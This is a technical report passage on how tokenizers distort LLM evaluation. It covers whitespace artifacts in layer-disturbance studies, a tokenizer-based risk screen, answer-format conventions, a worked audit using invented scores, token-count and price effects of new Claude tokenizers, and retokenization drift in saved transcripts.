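Only whitespace had a positive contrast, and it was 17 to 20 times as large as the overall figure. Of the twelve other values, eleven were clearly below zero and one, Gemma's value for content words, was close to zero. The contrast for numbers was negative in every model, although a specialization in mathematics should be easiest to see there.

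### Why disturbing late layers raised the score

The positive whitespace contrast arose because disturbing the late layers made the models better at predicting spaces in math. Accuracy on those spaces rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%.

This improvement can come from predicting a space regardless of whether one belongs there. Disturbing the late layers on GSM8K made a single space the most probable next token at 70% to 91% of positions. The models predicted a space about as often when the target was another token as when it was a space. Because a space is also the most common target in GSM8K, this default was often right. On Wikitext, the most common prediction became a comma or " and", and accuracy on spaces changed by at most 16 points.

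Mixing in an average probably removes information about the particular text and makes the model predict a common continuation. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that early layers, which have little information about the context, also favor common tokens. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions.

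An increase in accuracy counts as negative damage, so subtracting it makes the contrast larger. For Qwen, the late layers contributed +0.619 to the whitespace contrast and the early layers −0.101, for a total of +0.518. The early contribution was negative because disturbing the early layers also raised accuracy on spaces, by 11 points in GSM8K and 1 point in Wikitext. The whitespace result is therefore not evidence that mathematics depends more on early layers.

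### Giving both texts the same mixture

Instead of leaving out whitespace, a researcher can give both collections the same mixture of token types:

matched contrast = Σ over token types (share of targets × contrast for that type)

The next table does this for Qwen, using the shares in the two collections combined.

| Target tokens | Share (%) | Contrast | Share × contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | 5.3 | +0.518 | +0.0273 |
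| Content words | 43.4 | −0.008 | −0.0033 |
| Numbers | 14.4 | −0.018 | −0.0026 |
| Punctuation | 11.0 | −0.098 | −0.0108 |
| Function words | 25.9 | −0.026 | −0.0067 |
| Total | 100.0 | | +0.0039 |

Whitespace makes up only about one target in nineteen, but its contribution outweighs that of all other targets combined: 0.053 × 0.518 − 0.023 = +0.004. This total is less than a sixth of the original +0.025, but it is still positive, as are the totals for Llama (+0.018) and Gemma (+0.026).

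Using Wikitext's mixture for both collections gives −0.012 for Qwen, −0.012 for Llama and +0.007 for Gemma, so the sign reverses in only two of the three models. Given the contrasts above, the total becomes positive when whitespace exceeds about 4.6% of targets for Qwen, 3.9% for Llama and 1.8% for Gemma. Whitespace makes up 2.5% to 2.8% of Wikitext's targets, which is enough to make the total positive only for Gemma, whose other token types have weaker negative contrasts.

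The contrast is also positive when both collections have GSM8K's mix of tokens, at +0.021 for Qwen, +0.051 for Llama and +0.045 for Gemma, so unequal shares of whitespace don't fully explain the result. It is positive even when spaces in math are compared only with spaces in prose, because the disturbed models default to a space in one collection and not in the other. The mix of tokens determines how much this effect counts in the average.

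This is a form of aggregation bias, in which an average hides differences between groups, but it is not quite Simpson's paradox. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) defines that paradox as a relationship changing direction when the population is divided into groups. Here one group, whitespace, has the same sign as the total.

### Position and other checks

GSM8K solutions in this experiment end with "The answer is" and a number, so the effect might have come from that phrase or from the end of the text. Li and colleagues tested this with 200 texts from each collection. The whitespace contrast was positive in every quarter of the text for every model, ranging from +0.35 to +0.92. When they matched the positions of spaces in the two collections, the contrast was +0.447 for Qwen, +0.791 for Llama and +0.626 for Gemma. It was also positive for spaces at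 least 17 tokens from the final answer.

The researchers then counted every token that begins with a space as whitespace, which moved most ordinary words into that group. This reduced the whitespace contrast by a factor of more than eight, but it was still the largest positive value in each model.

### Predicting the risk from the tokenizer

Splitting a result by token type requires running the model. Li and colleagues also designed a screen that estimates the risk from tokenized text alone. It uses the average of three tokenizers and compares the two collections in three ways:

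- **Whitespace gap:** the share of whitespace targets in the first collection minus the share in the second.
- **Token length gap:** the average number of characters per token in the second collection minus the number in the first.
- **Mixture difference:** the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two mixtures of token types are identical.

A pair is high-risk if these values are at least 0.045, 0.50 and 0.01, respectively. It is low-risk if the whitespace gap is at most 0.020 and the token length gap is at most 0.35, in either direction. The screen also has a medium category and makes no prediction for ambiguous pairs or for source code with a lot of whitespace.

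To check the labels, the researchers calculated how much larger the contrast was for whitespace than for content words, then subtracted the same gap in a reference setting. In that setting, they graded the next token and mixed in activations from another text instead of an average. They predicted that the resulting score would be at least 0.35 for high-risk pairs and between −0.20 and 0.20 for low-risk pairs.

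They tested the screen on five pairs not used to set its thresholds. Two came from benchmarks used to evaluate DoLa, a method that compares early and late layers to make a model's answers more factual. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Pair | Predicted risk | Whitespace score | Contrast, all targets | Contrast without whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and TinyStories | High | 0.66 to 0.75 | +0.025 to +0.041 | −0.029 to −0.024 |
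| GSM8K and FACTOR-News | High | 0.53 to 0.79 | +0.034 to +0.047 | −0.027 to −0.018 |
| SQuAD and AG News | Low | −0.07 to 0.06 | −0.002 to +0.025 | −0.012 to +0.022 |
| AG News and Wikitext | Low | 0.04 to 0.12 | −0.019 to +0.005 | −0.017 to +0.005 |
| StrategyQA and FACTOR-News | Low | −0.05 to 0.03 | −0.007 to +0.001 | −0.008 to +0.001 |

All 15 scores fell in the predicted range. Across the high- and medium-risk pairs in the study, including those used to design the screen, all 14 results with a positive overall contrast became negative without whitespace. Among the other pairs, only 2 of 10 did.

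The 15 correct predictions are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers chose the ranges for the whitespace score after seeing the results for the pairs used to design the screen, so they call the evaluation exploratory. The exact cutoffs matter little, since any value from 0.13 to 0.52 would separate the high-risk scores from the low-risk ones. A more serious limit is that both high-risk pairs include GSM8K, so the test does not show that the screen can recognize a high-risk pair without it.

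The amount of whitespace alone is not enough to predict the effect. The whitespace gap between code and its documentation was 0.14, more than twice the gap between GSM8K and Wikitext, but the whitespace scores were only 0.04 to 0.14. In a separate sample of code, about 95% of whitespace targets were line breaks, indentation or runs of spaces, whereas those in GSM8K were all single spaces. The screen did not score the code-documentation pair, so it is of little help to researchers comparing code with prose.

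### A second imbalance, in accuracy

Whitespace is not the only difference that can produce a positive contrast. In the reference setting, content words had a small positive contrast of +0.009 to +0.015 in five models. One set of measurements for Qwen shows how this can happen:

| Accuracy on content words | GSM8K (%) | Wikitext (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 87.7 | 39.0 |
| Early layers disturbed | 5.0 | 3.5 |
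| Late layers disturbed | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Extra damage from disturbing early layers (points) | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The difference between 2.4 and 1.3 points gives a contrast of about +0.011. Both disturbances destroy nearly all the correct predictions, and the early one destroys slightly more. GSM8K has more correct predictions to lose, so the same small difference between layers amounts to more points there. When Li and colleagues matched the two collections on the share of targets that the undisturbed model predicts correctly, the contrast was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all five models. This effect is not a tokenization artifact, because a model that takes whole words as input could show it too.

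### How far the result reaches

Li and colleagues built the misleading comparison themselves and did not show that any published finding is wrong. They split the result by token type in only three models, which have 2 to 7 billion parameters. The large whitespace effect also depends on their choice of test. When they graded the next token instead of the one three places ahead, the whitespace contrast was −0.149 for Qwen, +0.208 for Llama and +0.231 for Gemma. When they kept the target three places ahead but mixed in activations from another text, the contrast was between −0.013 and +0.014.

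The objection may not apply to one published claim about layers and mathematics. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) disabled one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Disabling certain layers lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60% to 80%, while the largest drops on factual questions were 10% to 30%. They concluded that mathematical reasoning needs specialized layers. They graded final answers, so lone spaces did not count as separate targets. The layers they identified were in the middle and later parts of the models.

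The scoring method can change which layers look important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the resulting models on MMLU. With log-probability scoring, most of the damage came from removing the earliest layers. When the models wrote their answers, removing middle and later layers also caused large drops in performance.

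Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while content words did so around layer 20. A text with more determiners could therefore seem to need fewer layers than another, even if the model processes each kind of word the same way in both.

Differences in tokens can also make circuits look specialized. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. An automated method found different circuits for rare and common tokens, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for one frequency group also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups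 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the models used different computations for rare and common tokens. Their tests probably could have detected such a difference, because they did detect one in small models trained to use two separate mechanisms.

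## How should evaluators control for the tokenizer?

Evaluators should first decide whether the tokenizer is part of what they are judging. A buyer comparing products should test each model with its normal tokenizer, because the model will be used that way. A researcher making a claim about reasoning or internal structure has to separate out the tokenizer's effect. Both have to convert anything counted in tokens to a common unit. For example, the tokenizer that Anthropic introduced in 2026 turns the same text into about 30% more tokens than the previous one.

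### Part of the system or a nuisance?

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem et al., 2026) argues that the tokenizer is a core design decision rather than a preprocessing detail. If a tokenizer splits a customer's language or technical terms into many pieces, every request is slower and more expensive for as long as the model is in use. A test that removed this effect would hide the customer's extra delay and expense.

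Alqahtani and colleagues also answer five opposing views, including that current tokenizers work well enough everywhere and that existing tests show only small differences between them. They reply that more than 90% of common words are single tokens in most vocabularies, so tokenizers differ on only a small part of the input. This fits the earlier finding that large effects on long numbers almost disappear from benchmark averages.

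The other three views are that byte-level models make tokenizer design unnecessary, that models without tokens will replace it, and that developers should train the tokenizer together with the model. Alqahtani and colleagues reply that byte-level models need longer sequences and must learn to group bytes into words, that models without tokens are hard to scale, and that joint training can be unstable. None of these designs would solve the evaluator's problem today, since a byte-level model and one with a standard tokenizer still use different units.

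The paper is conceptual and has no new experiments. It recommends tokenizer statistics that take little compute and correlate with performance, but it also describes finding reliable ones as an open problem. The weak correlations that Lopardo and colleagues found suggest that this problem is hard.

Baeumel and colleagues give the best reason for isolating the tokenizer's effect. Researchers would consider labeling whole words and labeling single letters to be different tasks. By the same reasoning, if one model writes each number in one piece and another writes it digit by digit, a gap in their arithmetic scores may partly reflect what each had to learn.

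These positions apply to different questions. If one model scores nine points lower because of how its tokenizer groups digits, a buyer has good reason to choose the other model, but the gap is poor evidence that the first one reasons worse.

### Which convention to use

Once evaluators have chosen a question, they need a policy for details such as the space before an answer letter. The policies can lead to different conclusions from the same data, as they do for two of the models that *Mind the Gap* tested on MMLU:

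| Policy | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (%) | Qwen 2.5 72B (%) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare letter for both | 82.31 | 81.93 | Llama leads by 0.38 points |
| Leading space for both | 82.60 | 83.24 | Qwen leads by 0.64 points |
| Best convention for each | 82.60 | 83.24 | Qwen leads by 0.64 points |
| Range over both conventions | 82.31–82.60 | 81.93–83.24 | No clear leader |

Evaluators should apply the same rule to every model, even if that gives different models different settings. For the start-of-text token, a fair rule is to give each model the format it was trained on. Using one fixed convention for all models takes little work and is easy to reproduce, and letters with a leading space are the best-supported choice of convention.

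Testing each model with its best format avoids penalizing it for an unfamiliar one. However, the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, and this bias grows with the number of formats tried. Evaluators can remove the bias by choosing the format on one set of questions and scoring the model on another.

A range of scores across conventions shows whether a ranking depends on the convention, so it is worth reporting alongside a single score. But the range can be misleadingly wide if it includes formats that no user would produce, such as a prompt that ends in the middle of a token.

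Scoring free-form answers is usually the best way to compare products, although the program that extracts the answer can affect the score, as it did with DROP. *Mind the Gap* notes that using a second language model to extract answers is expensive and that the results can vary with the model used. Free-form answers also don't change how the tokenizer splits the question, so they would not have fixed GPT-3.5's errors on long additions.

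The last policy is to report results separately for models with different kinds of tokenization, such as single-digit and multi-digit number tokens. Readers can then compare models in the same group, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but they still can't tell whether Llama 3 is better at arithmetic than Qwen 2.5, which is in the other group. The groups also differ in training data and model size, and the right grouping depends on the subject, since tokenizers that treat numbers alike may split code or Turkish words differently. Separate results are therefore more useful as an additional table than as a replacement for the overall ranking.

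### An audit in six steps

The following procedure combines controls from the earlier sections. The two models and all their scores are invented.

**1. Stating the claim.** An evaluator has two models write answers to 1,000 arithmetic word problems. Model A scores 68.8% and Model B scores 78.0%. The evaluator wants to claim that Model B is better at arithmetic, not just that it gives more correct answers in ordinary use, so they have to separate the tokenizer's effect from arithmetic ability.

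**2. Inspect the tokens in the questions and answers.** The evaluator prints the tokens for a sample of complete prompts and answers, including the chat template. Model A groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Model B groups them from the right, so the same number becomes 1, 234 and 567. In 400 of the problems, at least one number has four, five or seven digits, so the two tokenizers split it differently. In the other 600, every number has at most three digits and is a single token for both models.

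*TokEval* can help with this step. It runs sixteen automatic checks on a tokenizer, including how it handles digits and whether decoding returns the original text, and displays the token boundaries in sample texts. These checks cover only the tokenizer, so the evaluator still has to look at the test prompts that the models actually receive.

**3. The evaluator varies splits that should not matter.** They add commas to the long numbers, as Singh and Strouse did, so that both models group the digits from the right.

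| Problems | A, plain (%) | A, commas (%) | B, plain (%) | B, commas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 with long numbers | 52.0 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| 600 with short numbers only | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| All 1,000 | 68.8 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

Commas change the text as well as the split, so the evaluator also tries commas that keep the grouping from the left, as in 123,456,7. Model A then scores 53% on the long numbers, which suggests that the regrouping, not the commas, caused the improvement. With an open model, the evaluator could instead change the token IDs without changing the text.

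**4. Test whether the effect differs between the models.** If commas helped both models equally, digit grouping would not explain the gap between them. The quantity to test is:

difference in effect = (A with commas − A plain) − (B with commas − B plain)

For the long numbers, this is 17 − 1 = 16 points. Suppose adding commas changes whether the answer is correct for 92 of Model A's answers and 28 of Model B's. If the changes in the two models are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 21 points, so the effect is clearly larger for Model A. Testing each model separately and finding a significant effect in only one would not show that the effect is larger in that model.

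**5. Rerun the comparison on matched items.** The 600 problems with short numbers are a matched set because both models receive each number as one token. Model B leads by 2 points on them. If the models disagree on 90 of these problems, the 95% interval is about −1 to 5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. These problems may also be easier, which could hide a real difference on harder ones. The comparison with commas is therefore a useful second check, and Model B leads by 2.8 points in it over all 1,000 problems.

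**6. Evaluators should report both results.** Model B scores 9.2 points higher than Model A when numbers are typed the usual way. Digit grouping at test time accounts for 6.4 of those points, and the remaining 2.8 are weak evidence that Model B is better at arithmetic. Model A's tokenizer may also have made arithmetic harder to learn, but evaluators can't measure that effect by changing the prompts.

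The same steps apply to studies of a model's internal states, with the probe controls described earlier replacing the commas. Evaluators should choose the alternative splits before seeing the results, because trying many and reporting the one that closes the gap would produce a false explanation.

### Context limits, budgets, prices and speed

Developers state many limits and prices in tokens, and a new tokenizer changes how much text these figures cover. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that the updated tokenizer would produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same input. Later models kept this tokenizer. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* reports an increase of about 30% in token counts over Haiku 4.5 and tells developers to recount the tokens in their prompts instead of reusing old counts.

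The increase in token count varies with the text. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, used Anthropic's counting service on one system prompt and got 5,039 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Opus 4.7, an increase of 46%. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that a developer measured an average increase of 32.5% for content from a coding tool and an increase of 47% for technical documentation. Evaluators therefore have to count the tokens in their own test set.

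The table applies the 30% estimate to Claude Sonnet 5, using the prices that Anthropic gives for it and its predecessor.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the same text | 1,000,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Input price per million tokens | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Input price for this text | $3.00 | $2.60 |
| Output price per million tokens | $15.00 | $10.00 |
| Output price for this text | $15.00 | $13.00 |
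| One-million-token context window, in Sonnet 4.6 tokens | 1,000,000 | 769,000 |

The price per token fell by a third, but the price of the same text fell by only 13%. The context window is the same size in tokens but holds 23% less text.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Epoch AI lists maximum context windows of 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and 1 million for Claude models. The 5% difference is weak evidence of which holds more text, because a change of tokenizer can alter a text's token count by several times that percentage. OpenAI also charges a higher rate for requests of over 272,000 input tokens, so its tokenizer helps determine whether that rate applies to a document.

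Evaluators can compare tokenizers by measuring their token counts against a fixed count of the same text. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, divided Anthropic's token counts by its own. For prompts of 50,000 to 128,000 tokens, the ratio rose from about 1.25 for Opus 4.6 to 1.65 for Opus 4.7, an increase of 32%. For prompts under 2,000 tokens, the increase was about 45%. Using the ratio corrects for differences in prompt length, but not for any change in the kind of text users sent.

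Evaluators also have to convert speeds before comparing models with different tokenizers. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* counts output tokens as each provider reports them, including hidden reasoning. If a new tokenizer uses 30% more tokens for the same text, a model that writes 100 tokens per second produces text about as fast as an older model that writes 77.

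Reasoning budgets are harder to compare because companies often hide the reasoning. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 omits the text of its reasoning by default, but the hidden tokens still count toward the output limit and the bill. An evaluator can see how many tokens the model used but can't convert them to bytes without the text. Even with the text, matching budgets by bytes would not equalize computation, since a model runs once for every token it writes. Buyers can use money per solved task as a practical budget. Researchers studying reasoning can report scores at several budgets instead of at one token limit.

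Factors other than the tokenizer can also raise the token count. Opus 4.7 reasons more than its predecessor at high effort settings, and Haiku 5.5 keeps its reasoning from earlier turns in context, which Haiku 4.5 did not. Counting the tokens in the same fixed text with both models isolates the tokenizer's share of the increase.

### Why saved text is not enough

Evaluators often save a model's answer as text and tokenize it again later to compute its log-probability or examine its activations. The new tokens differ from the original ones when the model generated a noncanonical sequence. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* calls this mismatch retokenization drift. In its example, a model generates "HAVING" as H + AVING, but the tokenizer encodes the saved word as HAV + ING.

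vLLM describes two other causes. Software may convert a model's tool call, a structured request to run a program, into a data object and back, which can change its spacing. Some software even corrects formatting errors on the way, so an evaluator who saves only the converted version could count a faulty tool call as valid. Different programs may also use slightly different chat templates for the same model.

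Multi-turn conversations are especially vulnerable, because many programs rebuild the whole prompt from the saved messages each turn. LMSYS (2026) warns that the token IDs for a message can then depend on when the program processes it and on the messages around it. The model would then continue from tokens that differ from the ones it generated.

These warnings mostly come from engineers who train models. NVIDIA lists retokenization among the causes of mismatched log-probabilities between generation and training, and Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) attributes unstable training to it. Neither source measures how much retokenization changes evaluation scores. The effect on a long text's total log-probability may be small, but it could be large for a rare word such as "Hypnopaturist". In a study of activations, even a likely alternative split can be a problem, because merging he + llo into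 a single token moves every later token one position earlier.

Hugging Face's rule is to "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The software keeps the model's original tokens and decodes a copy to check whether the model called a tool. It then tokenizes only the tool's result and adds it to the end. This works if adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, which Hugging Face found was true for 18 of 19 chat templates. The exception, Qwen3's, inserts an empty reasoning section before a tool call and removes it once the result arrives. A one-line change fixes this.

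Evaluators should store the token IDs of the prompt and the answer with the text, along with the tokenizer version and the chat template. vLLM has been able to return these IDs since version 0.10.2. If an agent replaces old messages with a summary, evaluators should store the prompt for every call, because the final transcript no longer shows what the model received earlier.

### What remains possible for closed models

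Evaluators of closed models usually can't choose token IDs or see the probability of every option. Some older workarounds have also disappeared. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejects requests in which the evaluator writes the start of the reply, so evaluators can't steer it toward an option letter that way. They can no longer set its temperature either, so they need repeated runs to measure random variation.

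Evaluators can use Anthropic's token-counting service, which accepts any Claude model, to compare how many tokens the same questions take in two model generations. The service returns only a total, so it doesn't show where the token boundaries are.

Evaluators can also change how text is split into tokens by editing the text itself, such as by adding commas to numbers or spaces between letters, as long as they include a control for the added characters. In a conversation with Haiku 5.5, they should make these changes from the start, because editing an earlier message invalidates the model's saved reasoning. Evaluators can also use free-form answers, match items and report costs in money without access to the model's internals. Together, these methods can show that a score is sensitive to formatting, but they are weaker evidence that the tokenizer is the cause.

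### Reporting checklist

Alqahtani and colleagues recommend reporting the number of tokens per 1,000 characters for each language, and the ratios between languages. The checklist adds the controls discussed above. "Tested" means that researchers have measured the effect of the control or of the problem it addresses. "Reasoned" means that the control follows from how tokenizers work but was not tested directly in the studies covered here.

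| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| The claim, and whether the tokenizer is part of the system being judged | Reasoned |
| The token IDs of one full prompt per model, including any start-of-text token | Tested: omitting the token can greatly increase loss |
| The answer-letter convention, with the score under the alternative | Tested on 15 models in *Mind the Gap* |
| Whether any prompt ends inside a token, and how the software handles it | Tested by Xu and colleagues and by Hayase and colleagues |
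| Scores with a different split of numbers or words | Tested within single models; reasoned as an explanation for a gap between two |
| The difference in this effect between models, with a confidence interval | Reasoned |
| Scores on items that the tokenizers split alike | Reasoned |
| Prediction loss in bits per byte | Follows from the arithmetic |
| Token counts for the test's own text, and cost in money | Tested for token counts; reasoned for rankings |
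| For probes, results by number of tokens per word | Tested in part by Wilcox and colleagues |
| Whether the evaluator saved the original token IDs | Reasoned for evaluation |
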